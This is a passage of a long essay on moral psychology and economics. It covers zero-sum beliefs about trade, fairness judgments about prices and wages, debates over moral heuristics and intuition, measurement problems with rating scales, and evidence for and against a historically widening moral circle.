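The trade creates a gain because the shirt goes to someone who values it more than it cost to supply. The price cancels out of the total gain and only determines how it is divided. Bargaining over the price is zero-sum, since each extra dollar for Tony is a dollar less for Sally, but it is a mistake to think the whole trade is zero-sum too.

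Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, tested how common this mistake is. They described eight purchases and four swaps to 86 Americans, who rated how much better or worse off each person was afterward. On average, participants thought the buyer ended up worse off in 2.5 of the eight purchases and the seller in 0.5. The team's later paper, *Win–Win Denial* (2021), gives results for each trade. When Sally paid Tony $30 for a shirt, 53.5% thought both gained, while 38.4% thought Tony gained and Sally lost. The share who thought both gained was 67.4% for a massage and 46.5% for a chocolate bar.

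Johnson and colleagues suggest that people confuse money with wealth, so whoever hands over money seems to lose. People also seem to forget that buyers have reasons for buying. When the descriptions added only a brief reason for each trade, such as that Sally "wanted the shirt", the share of participants who thought at least one of the twelve trades produced no overall gain fell from 88% to 39%. The error doesn't look like a deep conviction, since a short phrase can largely remove it.

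The swaps were meant to test an evolutionary explanation. Ancestral people bartered but had no money, so if zero-sum thinking arises because money is new, people should see the benefit of barter more easily than the benefit of buying with money. Participants saw it less easily. When neighbors swapped soy sauce for vinegar, only 31.4% thought both gained, and 43.0% thought neither did. This counts against the explanation, but the swaps were a poor imitation of ancestral trade. A trader who brought seashells inland offered something his partners couldn't get at home. In the study, by contrast, people exchanged a pencil for an eraser, or one chain's hamburger for another's. When no reason is given for such a swap, it is sensible to think it changes little.

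Some participants may have taken "better off" to mean richer. In another experiment, the researchers defined the term to include pleasure and convenience, and excluded anyone who misapplied it. Participants still thought buyers lost in about 42% of purchases. The figure fell to 26% when they first had to say which item each person preferred. Everyone in this analysis had answered that Sally preferred the shirt to the $30. Even those who still thought a buyer lost weren't necessarily confused, since people sometimes want a chocolate bar and regret it afterward.

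### When both sides gain but the price seems unfair

People can understand that both sides gain from a trade and still object to how the gain is split. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% called this unfair. McGraw Hill's *Ethical dilemmas*, a teaching exercise based on the survey, reports that 74% thought it unfair for a store to auction its last popular doll before Christmas.

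Most respondents accepted that a grocer could pass on a higher wholesale price, but not that he could charge more because a shortage had left him with the only supply, as James Kwak notes in a blog post on the survey. They judged wages similarly. When a shop cut an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour because others would work for less, 83% called it unfair. If the employee left and the shop paid a replacement $7, only 27% called it unfair.

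Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers with a principle of dual entitlement, quoted in *Pricing Fairness in a Pandemic* (Friedman and Toubia, 2021). Under this principle, customers and workers are entitled to the terms they are used to, and firms are entitled to their usual profit. A firm may therefore protect its profit when costs rise, but may not increase it just because customers or workers have become more desperate.

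Someone who would pay $50 for a shovel gains at either price, so the buyer can benefit even if people call the increase unfair. An economist might reply that a higher price leaves shovels for those who need them most and encourages stores to stock more before the next storm. These are factual claims, and the first is doubtful when some customers are much poorer than others. Someone could accept both claims and still think a store shouldn't profit from an emergency.

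Factual mistakes can also affect judgments of fairness. Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat's *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* proposes a model in which customers can't see a firm's costs and partly mistake a rise in costs for a rise in its profit margin. They then resent a price increase they would have accepted if they had known the reason. The model assumes that customers make this mistake, but it shows how an apparent moral disagreement could disappear once people have the facts.

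Fairness judgments also change with experience. In the experiments reported in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, buyers used to high prices were more likely to consider high prices fair than buyers used to low ones. If there is an evolved rule, it may only be to compare an offer with the usual terms, which the market supplies.

### Does zero-sum belief follow experience?

The strongest evidence that experience affects zero-sum belief comes from Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. They surveyed about 20,400 Americans on whether gains for one country, ethnic group, income class or citizenship group generally come at the expense of others, and combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. People who saw gains as zero-sum for one of these kinds of group tended to see them that way for the rest.

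Respondents who had higher incomes than their parents held less zero-sum views. For each step they had climbed above their parents on a five-step income scale, the index was 0.022 lower, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Falling below one's parents had no clear effect. Immigrants scored 0.044 lower than people whose families had been in the country for generations, and children of immigrants scored 0.030 lower. Black respondents held the most zero-sum views of any racial group, and those with enslaved ancestors held more zero-sum views than other Black respondents.

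Younger Americans were also more zero-sum than older ones, which fits the slower growth in poorer Americans' incomes since 1970. But age itself could explain this, so Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey to compare people of the same age whose countries had grown at different rates. Among 91,029 people, those whose countries had grown faster during their first 20 years were less zero-sum. The difference was small. Growth five percentage points faster every year, an enormous gap, predicted an index only about 0.02 lower.

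These are all correlations, and people who chose to emigrate may already have believed that they could get ahead without harming anyone. But the results are hard to reconcile with a fixed belief inherited from the Pleistocene, since families in the same country differ in ways that match their histories. The results are compatible with an evolved capacity to learn whether one's surroundings are zero-sum, a flexible response like the water flea's armor.

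Chinoy and colleagues also describe a more recent mismatch. In farming villages with little trade or new technology, one family could often get more land or livestock only if another got less. Parents could pass on the belief that one family's gain is often another's loss, which was accurate there, to children who live in a growing economy. Such beliefs would be out of date by generations rather than tens of thousands of years, and a few generations of growth might change them.

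### When suspicion is accurate

Some exchanges have losers. Slavery is an extreme case, since the enslaver takes another person's labor by force. When descendants of enslaved people distrust claims that everyone gains from an exchange, they may have learned something true about how their society worked.

A voluntary trade can also harm a buyer who lacks information. Suppose Sally pays $30 for a shirt she thinks is worth $45 to her, but it falls apart in the wash and turns out to be worth $10. She loses $20 and Tony gains $12, so the trade destroys $8 of value. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how whole markets can suffer when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Participants in the experiments by Johnson and colleagues may have had this risk in mind, since they thought buyers lost more often with goods than with services. Of the eight purchases, they rated the buyer's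 outcome worst for a $33,000 car, where a mistake would cost the most.

Unequal power mainly affects how people divide the gain from a trade. If a town has only one employer, a worker may accept a low wage because the alternative is no wage. Both are better off than they would be without the job, but the employer can keep most of the gain. The worker can understand that both sides gain and still complain of exploitation.

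Trade between countries can also harm people who are not party to it. Suppose cheaper imports save 10 million shoppers $20 each and cost 1,000 factory workers $50,000 each. The shoppers gain $200 million and the workers lose $50 million. A worker who says that others gained at her expense is right, but she would be wrong to conclude that the country as a whole is poorer. The shoppers' gain is large enough to compensate every worker, but she is still worse off unless she receives that compensation.

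## Are these intuitions errors or sensible rules?

People who object to stores raising the price of snow shovels after a storm, or to pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, may be using moral heuristics, which are simple rules that usually work. Some researchers study how these rules cause moral mistakes, while others study why they succeed. Both groups agree that a rule can work in one setting and fail in another, but they disagree about how often moral rules fail and whether careful calculation would do better.

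### Rules applied where their reasons run out

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) argues in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* that moral heuristics are pervasive and often produce errors. A heuristic replaces a hard question with an easier one. For example, someone deciding whether a company acted wrongly may instead ask whether it knew that people would die.

Suppose one company knows that its product will kill ten of its ten million customers. Another knows that its product gives each of its ten million customers a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases, but Sunstein predicted, without data, that people would punish the first company more severely. He thinks people follow a rule against knowingly causing death, which works well in everyday life but would also make it wrong for any government to build a highway, since some drivers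 will certainly die on it.

Koehler and Gershoff tested a similar idea with air bags. Participants chose between two cars at the same price. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash and a 0.01% chance of being killed by the air bag. More than two-thirds chose the first car, which nearly doubled their risk. When no safety device was to blame for the extra deaths, people preferred a risk of 1.01% to one of 2%. Sunstein attributes the choice of the first car to a rule of punishing betrayals of trust, which is sensible for babysitters and security guards but not for air bags. Choosing the first car is a mistake for anyone who wants to survive, whatever their moral theory, but it is hardly a moral judgment, since only the chooser's own life is at stake.

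The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses a more demanding standard. He treats systematic departures from the options with the best results as biases. In experiments he ran with Ilana Ritov, people were reluctant to vaccinate a hypothetical child if the vaccine could cause death, even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child. Baron counts this reluctance as a bias because it leads to more deaths. Someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one may regard it as principled.

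### When ignoring information helps

In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer replies that this research judges heuristics by a standard people can rarely meet. To calculate the best action, a person has to know every option, all its possible results and how likely each result is. People are given this information in trolley stories but usually lack it in everyday life. Gigerenzer argues that when information is scarce, a simple rule can be both quicker and more accurate than a complex calculation.

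His main example comes from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method that calculates the best mix of assets from their past performance, but he divided his own retirement savings equally among his investment options. Later research found that equal division outperformed the calculated mix even when the method had ten years of data. With 50 assets, the method would need about 500 years of data to do better. A short record contains many chance fluctuations, which distort the calculated mix. Equal division avoids this problem because it doesn't use past performance.

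Ecological rationality is the fit between a simple rule and the environment where people use it. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer describe the study of ecological rationality as explaining how people's heuristics make use of the structure of information around them. Organ donation shows how much the environment can matter. Gigerenzer thinks most people follow the rule "if there is a default, do nothing about it". In a survey, 81% of Swedes and 69% of Danes said they would donate an organ after death. About 86% of Swedes were potential donors, because the law presumed consent, but only about 4% of Danes were, because they had to sign up. Judged by what people said they wanted, the same rule worked well in Sweden and badly in Denmark.

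The investment example is an imperfect guide to morality, because investors agree that more money is better. Gigerenzer says that his approach doesn't tell people which moral goals to have. It also doesn't show that simple rules usually beat calculation. In *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, a reply to an earlier essay by Gigerenzer, Sunstein (2005) insists that moral heuristics do lead to moral errors. Both can be right, since a rule that beats calculation in most cases can still fail badly in some.

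### A worked comparison

Suppose someone can either follow a one-cue rule, such as helping whoever is visibly in distress, or calculate which act would do the most good. The rule is right 90% of the time in a familiar setting and 60% in an unfamiliar one. Calculation is right 95% of the time in the familiar setting and 75% in the unfamiliar one, or 65% if information there is very scarce. The person loses 100 points for a wrong answer and 8 for the effort of calculating.

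| Setting | Expected cost of the rule | Expected cost of calculating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 5 + 8 = 13 | Rule |
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 25 + 8 = 33 | Calculation |
| Unfamiliar, very little information | 40 | 35 + 8 = 43 | Rule |

If r is the accuracy of the rule, s the accuracy of calculation, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of calculating, a person should calculate when

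(s − r) × L > c.

In the familiar setting, calculation is more accurate than intuition, but not by enough to justify the effort unless a mistake loses more than 160 points. Governments should probably calculate more often than individuals do, because their mistakes can do more harm. For a bystander who sees a child drowning, the burden of calculating, c, is enormous, because the child may die while the bystander thinks.

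People often don't know which setting they are in. Suppose information isn't especially scarce, and let q be the probability that the setting is unfamiliar. The expected loss is then 10 + 30q from following the rule and 13 + 20q from calculating, so calculating is better whenever q is above 30%. A person therefore doesn't need to be sure that a problem is unfamiliar before setting the rule aside.

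People who calculate which option is best can also persuade themselves that it is the convenient one, and a crude rule against lying makes this harder. Sunstein accepts that, partly for this reason, people who use simple rules may make fewer moral mistakes than people who try to judge each case on its merits.

### Greene on unfamiliar problems

In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) argues that people should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar, meaning that they have inadequate evolutionary, cultural and personal experience of it. Automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them. This can happen through natural selection, as with a fear of snakes, through personal experience, as with a hot stove, or through culture, as when people who have never been hurt by a gun fear guns. Greene suspects that climate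 change and global poverty are unfamiliar problems, in which case automatic responses would handle them well only by luck.

Greene thinks that judgments about rights and duties come mainly from automatic emotional responses, while judgments about overall results come mainly from conscious reasoning. He concludes that people should lean toward consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right, when they face unfamiliar problems.

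This step is weaker than the first. It rests partly on brain scans, and Dale (2020) points out in *Neurons and normativity* that one region in Greene's supposed reasoning network is associated mainly with emotion, while another also appears in his emotional network. People can also reason their way to a duty, or feel strongly that they should save the larger group. Even if Greene is right about the brain, the worked comparison shows that his advice also depends on calculation being enough of an improvement over the rule. Otherwise, even a rule that is only 60% reliable is still worth following.

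### Railton's reply

The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 2014 that intuitions are smarter than Greene suggests, because people learn them and keep updating them. Greene describes Railton's case in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017) before answering it. Railton imagines a defense lawyer who has overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. She was relying on what she had learned over years in courtrooms, though she couldn't have put it into words.

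Railton applies the same idea to a story in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, using contraception, and come to no harm. Most people condemn them but struggle to say why. Railton compares the siblings' choice to playing Russian roulette with their relationship, so the intuition may reflect a real danger even though nothing went wrong. He has also informally asked people about pushing an innocent person into a terrorist with a bomb to save a busload of passengers. Most approved, which suggests that people don't simply object to all pushing.

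Greene accepts much of this. He used to suggest that the aversion to pushing someone was a specialized, innate response, but by 2017 he thought it was mostly learned and that any genetic influence probably worked through general learning systems. This weakens the claim that the footbridge intuition is left over from the Pleistocene. Greene still distrusts the intuition because learned responses can also fail in new situations.

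He compares people with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. If researchers feed the rat until it loses interest in food and then return it to the lever, it sometimes keeps pressing. Repeated rewards have attached a good feeling to the action itself, so the rat presses without considering what the lever delivers. Similarly, a learned aversion to pushing someone doesn't disappear in a hypothetical case where a push saves five lives.

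On Greene's account, a learned intuition is reliable only if the person learned from cases that resemble the new one and the feedback rewarded the right things. The lawyer meets both conditions. Someone whose neighbors reward hostility to outsiders gets plenty of feedback but learns the wrong lesson from it. Greene therefore expects intuitions to work fairly well for conflicts between self-interest and the good of one's own group, and badly for conflicts between groups.

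Railton says that intuitions will be biased if the experience behind them is biased, so he and Greene differ mostly in emphasis. Greene supports his pessimism by saying that conflicting moral intuitions must be wrong at least half the time. If one answer is correct, this is true of any two people who contradict each other, but not of a whole population. If 90% of people have one intuition and 10% have the opposite one, perhaps only the 10% are wrong.

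### How can anyone measure unfamiliarity?

Dale argues that Greene's idea of unfamiliarity is too vague to use because every decision is partly familiar and partly new. Even someone driving for the first time relies on evolved abilities such as judging distance, and has probably watched other people drive. Familiarity also varies between people. For example, the daughter of climate scientists may have thought about climate change all her life. If each person has to judge whether a problem is unfamiliar to them, they need to know how much their own minds rely on habit, and people are poor at judging this.

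The definition may also be circular. It counts a problem as unfamiliar when people's experience of it is inadequate, but we may need to know that their responses are wrong before we can call their experience inadequate. Greene suggests disagreement as a practical sign of unfamiliarity, but people also disagree about ancient problems, such as how to punish a thief.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offer a better test. In a 2009 paper that Greene quotes, they conclude that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Researchers can investigate both conditions without deciding which moral judgments are correct. By this test, the climate scientists' daughter may be less of an exception than Dale thinks, because although she has thought about climate change for years, she has never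 seen whether any of her choices prevented a flood.

This test is a matter of degree, since feedback can be more or less frequent and clear. It also applies to reasoning, because a person who calculates the effects of a climate policy relies on assumptions that may have had little testing too.

### Mistaken by what standard?

Whether an intuition is an error depends on the standard used to judge it, as with the three described earlier. Baron judges intuitions by their results, so people who reject consequentialism can reject many of his examples. They can also argue that consequentialism is itself a heuristic that usually works but sometimes supports terrible acts.

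Sunstein tries to avoid this dispute by assuming only that consequences matter to some extent, but not all of his examples avoid it. He criticizes the philosopher Michael Sandel for objecting to tradable pollution permits, saying that Sandel overextends a good rule, that nobody should be able to pay for permission to do wrong, to an activity that society wants to reduce rather than abolish. Sandel's stated reason is that permits remove the moral stigma from pollution. One can disagree with him, but this is a considered reason rather than an unnoticed shortcut. *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005) argues more generally that people deliberately maintain some rules, even if the rules began as automatic feelings, and that researchers should distinguish these from heuristics.

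Inconsistency is easier to establish. Maureen Cropper and colleagues asked people to choose between saving lives now and saving more lives in 100 years, and the answers implied that one life today was worth 45 in a century. But when researchers asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most said the two were equally bad. Some people may have expected future medicine to save the later victims anyway. Unless that explains the difference, the two answers rest on conflicting principles, though the conflict doesn't show which answer to give up.

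Insensitivity to the number of victims is also fairly easy to criticize, because most people accept that more victims of the same harm deserve more help. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that this principle applies only to comparisons between similar harms. Experiments about helping sick children or oil-covered birds therefore can't show that it is a mistake to think one case of extreme suffering outweighs any number of mild discomforts.

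### When the rating scale produces the mistake

Some apparent moral errors may come from how researchers ask their questions. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (Chituc, Crockett and Scholl, 2026) reports nine experiments on this problem. On ordinary rating scales, participants could seem to judge a humiliating prank as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or more so.

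The likely reason is that labels such as "very immoral" are relative. As Chituc (2025) explains, someone who says they have a small house and a big dog doesn't mean that the dog is larger than the house. Suppose pranks range in wrongness from 0 to 25 and war crimes from 0 to 1,000. A prank at 20 and a war crime at 800 are both four-fifths of the way up their own range, so people who see only one of them might give either an 8 out of 10. On rating scales, people scored the war crime as worse only when they judged the two acts together.

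The result disappeared when Chituc and colleagues used magnitude estimation, in which people judge each act against an explicit benchmark. For example, if stealing a bicycle counts as 10, an act five times as wrong gets 50. With a benchmark, people rated the war crime as worse whether they saw one act or both.

The choice of method also mattered in the debate over moral luck. Kneer and Machery note in *No luck for moral luck* that philosophers and psychologists often assume people judge lucky and unlucky wrongdoers differently, such as two equally careless drivers of whom only one hits a pedestrian. When Chituc and colleagues applied magnitude estimation to a recent study of moral luck, the results supported essentially the opposite conclusion.

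Showing people both acts isn't a complete solution, because the order in which they judge them can matter. In seven experiments with 6,075 Americans, *Reluctance to Downplay* found that people who judged a lesser wrong first readily condemned the worse one more, but people who judged the worse one first often condemned the lesser one just as strongly. In *Is an eye truly for an eye?* (Tan, Anderson and Basu, 2025), participants compared two people whose acts differed in magnitude, and the difference affected judgments of responsibility more when the acts were good than when they were bad. A reluctance to play down the lesser wrong could produce part of that gap.

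Fixed reference points also have a drawback. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* gave 151 students a scale from 0 to 100 with six labeled crimes, including a fatal stabbing at 35 and a bomb that kills 20 people at 70. These labels make it harder for each student to use a private standard. But they also imply that killing 20 people is only twice as bad as killing one, so this scale would be a poor way to test whether people are sensitive to the number of victims.

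### Which findings are at risk?

Findings are most open to doubt when separate groups rate different acts or feelings on a labeled scale. For example, similar sympathy ratings for one sick child and for eight are weak evidence that people feel the same about both, because "very sympathetic" may mean more when people have a larger tragedy in mind. Donations are stronger evidence of scope insensitivity because a dollar is the same amount in every group, though donors may still not know how much would be generous.

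Each participant in the experiments on personal force rated only one version of the footbridge story, so ratings of different versions may not be fully comparable. If a push makes people think of murders and a switch makes them think of accidents, they will compare the push with murders and the switch with accidents. That would probably hide some of the difference between the two acts rather than create one, so the basic effect of force seems fairly reliable.

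The claim that force matters mainly when harm is a means is more vulnerable because it compares the sizes of two differences. Such comparisons usually assume that the step from 2 to 3 on a rating scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) shows that this assumption can change a result. An earlier study had found no significant evidence that intentions matter more for some kinds of wrongdoing than for others, but the difference became significant when researchers reanalyzed the same data using only the order of the ratings.

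Comparisons between cultures raise a similar problem, because groups may use the same labels differently. In four experiments summarized in a Stanford University profile of Chituc, women appeared to feel anger more intensely than men on labeled scales, but the difference vanished on a scale designed for comparing groups. The apparently weaker effect of personal force in Western countries could therefore reflect how people there use the scale.

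Measuring choices and actions avoids most of these problems. Participants who said which step toward extinction was worse compared the outcomes directly, and students who decided whether to shock a mouse didn't have to translate a feeling into a number. For personal force, researchers could ask one group to rate the push and another to rate the switch, giving both groups the same benchmark. If the push still received a much higher rating, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the scale.

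## Has moral concern widened over history?

Experiments can't show how moral concern changes over centuries, but many historians and philosophers believe it has widened from the family to the tribe, the nation, all of humanity and eventually animals. They call this a widening of the moral circle, which is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts, together with how heavily it counts them. Human genes have changed little since ancient Rome, so if the circle has widened a great deal since then, the same evolved psychology can produce very different treatment of outsiders.

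### From Lecky to Pinker

The Irish historian William Lecky gave the claim that moral concern has widened its best-known form in his *History of European Morals* (1869). Skeptics about an innate moral sense had pointed out that civilized societies once accepted infanticide, slavery and gladiator fights. Lecky replied that different ages share a tendency rather than a standard. All of them regard kindness as a virtue, but later ones extend it to more beings. His evidence was what people in each period praised, tolerated and did. In the book's preface (online as *Lecky on writing a history of morals*), he distinguishes how fully people practice a virtue from how highly they rank it among the virtues. This allowed for losses as well as gains, and he thought compassion had grown while heroism and reverence had declined.

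In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) relies mainly on rules and the reasons people gave for them. The Bible let the Hebrews keep foreigners as slaves permanently, but not fellow Hebrews. Plato urged Greeks at war not to enslave other Greeks or destroy their houses, but he allowed both against non-Greeks. France confiscated the property foreigners owned there when they died, until the revolutionary assembly ended the practice in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood. Napoleon's legal code soon limited this protection to foreigners whose own countries treated the French equally well, and France dropped that restriction in 1819. Singer chose these examples to illustrate a trend, so they can't show how typical it was. He also says that practice lags far behind principle.

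In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker relied much more on statistics, especially rates of violent death. He also described what he called the Rights Revolutions, which The New Atlantis' *Swords into Syllogisms* summarizes as growing revulsion at violence against ethnic minorities, women, homosexuals, children and animals. Violence is easier to count than concern, but it can fall even if concern doesn't widen. A man who stops robbing travelers because the king's officers will hang him may care about travelers no more than before. A review in Commonweal objects that Pinker's trends are spread across millennia and have quite different causes, so they may not form a single process.

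### The abolition of slavery

The abolition of slavery is the strongest evidence that moral concern has widened. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas, and in 1750 few Europeans campaigned against the trade. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and an 1833 act ended slavery in most of its empire, where about 800,000 people were enslaved. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil did so in 1888. Today no country's law recognizes one person's ownership of another.

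The change was neither steady nor complete. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. In the United States, the number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, although the Declaration of Independence had stated that all men are created equal. Britain paid £20 million to compensate slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners for several years. The International Labour Organization estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labor in 2021, which is about seven times the number enslaved in the United States in 1860 but only about 0.35% of the world's population.

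### Better laws for animals, and many more animals

In 1822, Britain made it a crime to beat or mistreat cattle, horses and sheep. An 1835 act also protected dogs and banned bull-baiting and cockfighting. Many countries now have laws against cruelty to animals, and since 2012 the European Union has banned the barren wire cages that used to house most of its laying hens.

Over the same period, people began to farm far more animals. According to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, the world slaughtered about 8 billion land animals for meat in 1961 and more than 80 billion in 2022. Population growth explains only part of the increase, since the number per person rose from about 2.6 to 10. About nine in ten are chickens, most of which live in crowded industrial sheds. If the number of animals rises tenfold, the average animal's suffering has to fall by 90% to keep the total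 from growing.

Animal welfare laws often leave out the most numerous animals. Since 1958, the United States has required slaughterhouses to stun livestock before killing them, but it doesn't apply the rule to poultry, and Americans eat more than 9 billion chickens a year.

These numbers don't show that people care less about animals than they did in 1961. A steer provides more meat than a hundred chickens, so someone who switches from beef to chicken to save money causes many more deaths without caring any less about animals. The case shows that a society can express more concern for a group, and pass laws to protect it, while harming far more of its members.

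### Two studies of books that seem to disagree

In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) looked for a less selective record in the words of millions of English books from the 1830s to the 1990s. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a computer program assigns to a word based on the words that tend to appear around it. Each list can be pictured as an arrow. The arrows for "fork" and "knife" point in similar directions because similar words appear around them, while the arrows for "fork" and "sky" do not. A measure of similarity runs from 1 for arrows that point the same way to −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

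Leach and colleagues chose 84 words for people, animals and nature, such as "sister", "pauper", "enemy", "pig" and "river". They compared each with 18 words for concern, such as "care" and "sympathy", and 11 for indifference, such as "apathy" and "neglect". Before standardization, a word's score is

average similarity to concern words − average similarity to indifference words.

If "pauper" has an average similarity of 0.25 to the concern words and 0.20 to the indifference words, it scores 0.05. The researchers used separate embeddings for each decade to see whether scores rose.

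Scores rose modestly on average. They rose more for marginalized groups than for family and allies, and by the end of the period marginalized groups scored about as high as allies. The rise remained when the researchers adjusted for a general increase in positive language, and it also appeared in fiction. As expected, family members scored highest over the whole period, and outsiders such as enemies and strangers scored lowest. But animals scored higher than marginalized people, which suggests that the measure is crude. For example, a manual on caring for chickens could raise the score for "chicken" even if its readers only want more eggs, and a plea for neglected children could lower the score for children because "neglected" counts as a word for indifference.

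Jetter (2026), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, reached a far more pessimistic conclusion from 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000. He counted words from a standard dictionary of moral language. Words about care, harm and fairness count as universal, because those values can apply to anyone. Words about loyalty and authority count as communal, because those values depend on belonging to a group. His main measure subtracts the communal share of all words from the universal share. It fell in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian, and he found the same pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. The working paper, Jetter (2024), gives these figures for American English:

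| | 1800–1809 | 1991–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal words | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| Communal words | 0.65% | 0.72% |
| Difference | −0.26 points | −0.39 points |

The decline also appeared in fiction and in a random sample of up to 6,000 books a year, so the growing number of scientific books probably doesn't explain it. In at least four of the languages, the measure began to rise again in the second half of the twentieth century. Jetter suggests this may be why commentators who lived through those decades believe the circle is expanding.

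Both studies relied mainly on Google's collection of scanned books, but they can both be right because they measured different things. Jetter counted how often writers used moral words, whoever they were writing about. Leach and colleagues measured which beings tended to be mentioned alongside those words. Suppose that in every million words, older books mention care 1,000 times, 50 of them in connection with the poor, and newer books mention it 800 times, 80 of them in connection with the poor. Care is mentioned less often in the newer books, but the share of mentions connected with the poor has doubled from 5% to 10%.

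Leach and colleagues' method therefore measures more directly whose interests count. A passage about a mother's care for her own daughter adds to Jetter's universal total, although it shows no concern for strangers. Jetter's dictionary also counts "protect" as universal but "law" and "nation" as communal, so the sentence "The law must protect every nation" lowers his main measure.

Neither method can show how much anyone cared. People may write more about cruelty when there is more of it or when they have just begun to object to it, and less once they have stopped it. Most people in 1830 never published a book, and enslaved people rarely had the chance. Word counts are better evidence of what published authors chose to discuss, and in what terms, than of what most people felt or did.

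### Who has left the circle?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that the usual story of an expanding moral circle leaves out everyone who has been dropped from it. The largest group is the gods. In Herodotus, the god Pan complains to a messenger that Athens has neglected him, and the Athenians take the complaint seriously and make amends. Greek cities consulted oracles on matters of state and filled the temples at Delphi with gifts. Branwen adds that even modern believers rarely let the wishes of a god or spirit stop a profitable building project.

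The dead have also lost moral standing. Greek and Roman families kept land partly because their ancestors were buried there and needed offerings. When William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, one of his main purposes was to have people pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, but the college now has one and says two prayers a year for him. In the centuries after Wykeham, Europeans dug up Egyptian mummies and ground them into paint.

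Branwen argues that people who count only the additions assume their conclusion. When modern society includes a new group, they call it progress, and when it excludes one, they say the group doesn't exist or never mattered. Some of his other examples concern living people. When an article he quotes was written, American prisons held at least 50,000 men in solitary confinement, and he doubts that this is kinder than a fixed number of lashes.

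One reply is that people stopped caring about Pan because they stopped believing in him. Branwen himself quotes C. S. Lewis, who said it is no moral advance to stop executing witches if one no longer believes in them. But if we accept this reply, we also have to set aside widenings that came from new factual beliefs. If someone starts to care about fish only after learning that fish feel pain, their principle that pain matters may not have changed.

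Concern for living humans may therefore still have widened, but the objection undermines the idea of a single circle of concern that grows in every direction. It also undermines the prediction that animals must come next, which assumes that the circle always expands.

### Judging the past by present values

Even a complete list of gains and losses wouldn't settle whether the change was an improvement. People today approve of abolition partly because they grew up with the values that abolition helped to spread. Judged by those values, earlier societies look worse the more they differed from ours. William of Wykeham might see the last six centuries as a moral decline because the living broke their promises to the dead.

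Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Anderson and Philip Kitcher, try to escape this circle by judging how people reached their moral views rather than the views themselves (discussed in Blunden and Lane 2024, *Vindicating universalism*). When slaveholding societies debated slavery, powerful people could ignore the testimony of enslaved people. Anderson and Kitcher treat this as a flaw in the method, much like leaving the patients who got worse out of a medical trial. A debate in which everyone affected is heard should be less biased, and its conclusions more trustworthy.

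Blunden and Lane reply that this method assumes that every human being's view deserves equal weight, which is the principle it was supposed to support. They defend the principle instead by arguing that it helps large societies of strangers cooperate. This argument gives people in such societies a reason to keep the principle, but it doesn't prove that earlier societies were mistaken.

Whether moral concern widened is a separate question from whether it should have. A historian who thinks slavery was acceptable could still agree that the law now protects people it once treated as property. Present values complicate the factual question mainly when people use them to choose which beings to consider, as Branwen's examples show.

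### What might have caused the changes?

Scaruffi (2014), in *On Steven Pinker's "The Better Angels of our Nature"*, lists the courts, commerce, cosmopolitanism, rationality and feminism among the changes that Pinker thinks rewarded peaceful traits over violent ones. Others credit prosperity or religion. The next section covers whether argument alone can widen concern, but abolition and farming provide some evidence on the other explanations.

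Wealth can make generosity easier to afford. Britain could afford to compensate its slave owners, and a rich shopper can pay more for eggs from uncaged hens. But as people get richer, they tend to eat more meat. Concern for strangers may also increase wealth. Blunden and Lane cite research in which societies with less favoritism toward family and compatriots had better institutions, which in turn predicted higher productivity.

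States have both widened and narrowed the circle of moral concern. After 1807 the British navy seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed roughly 150,000 people, which private sympathy could not have done. But states had also protected slavery for centuries, and France restored it soon after abolishing it. Judicial torture followed a similar course. According to Branwen, it spread through northern Europe with Roman rule, gave way to juries and fines, returned when centralizing states revived Roman law, and later disappeared again.

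Trade gives people a reason to deal fairly with strangers, but only with those whose cooperation they need. A Liverpool merchant had to be honest with his bankers and suppliers, but he could still grow rich by selling enslaved people, who had no say in it.

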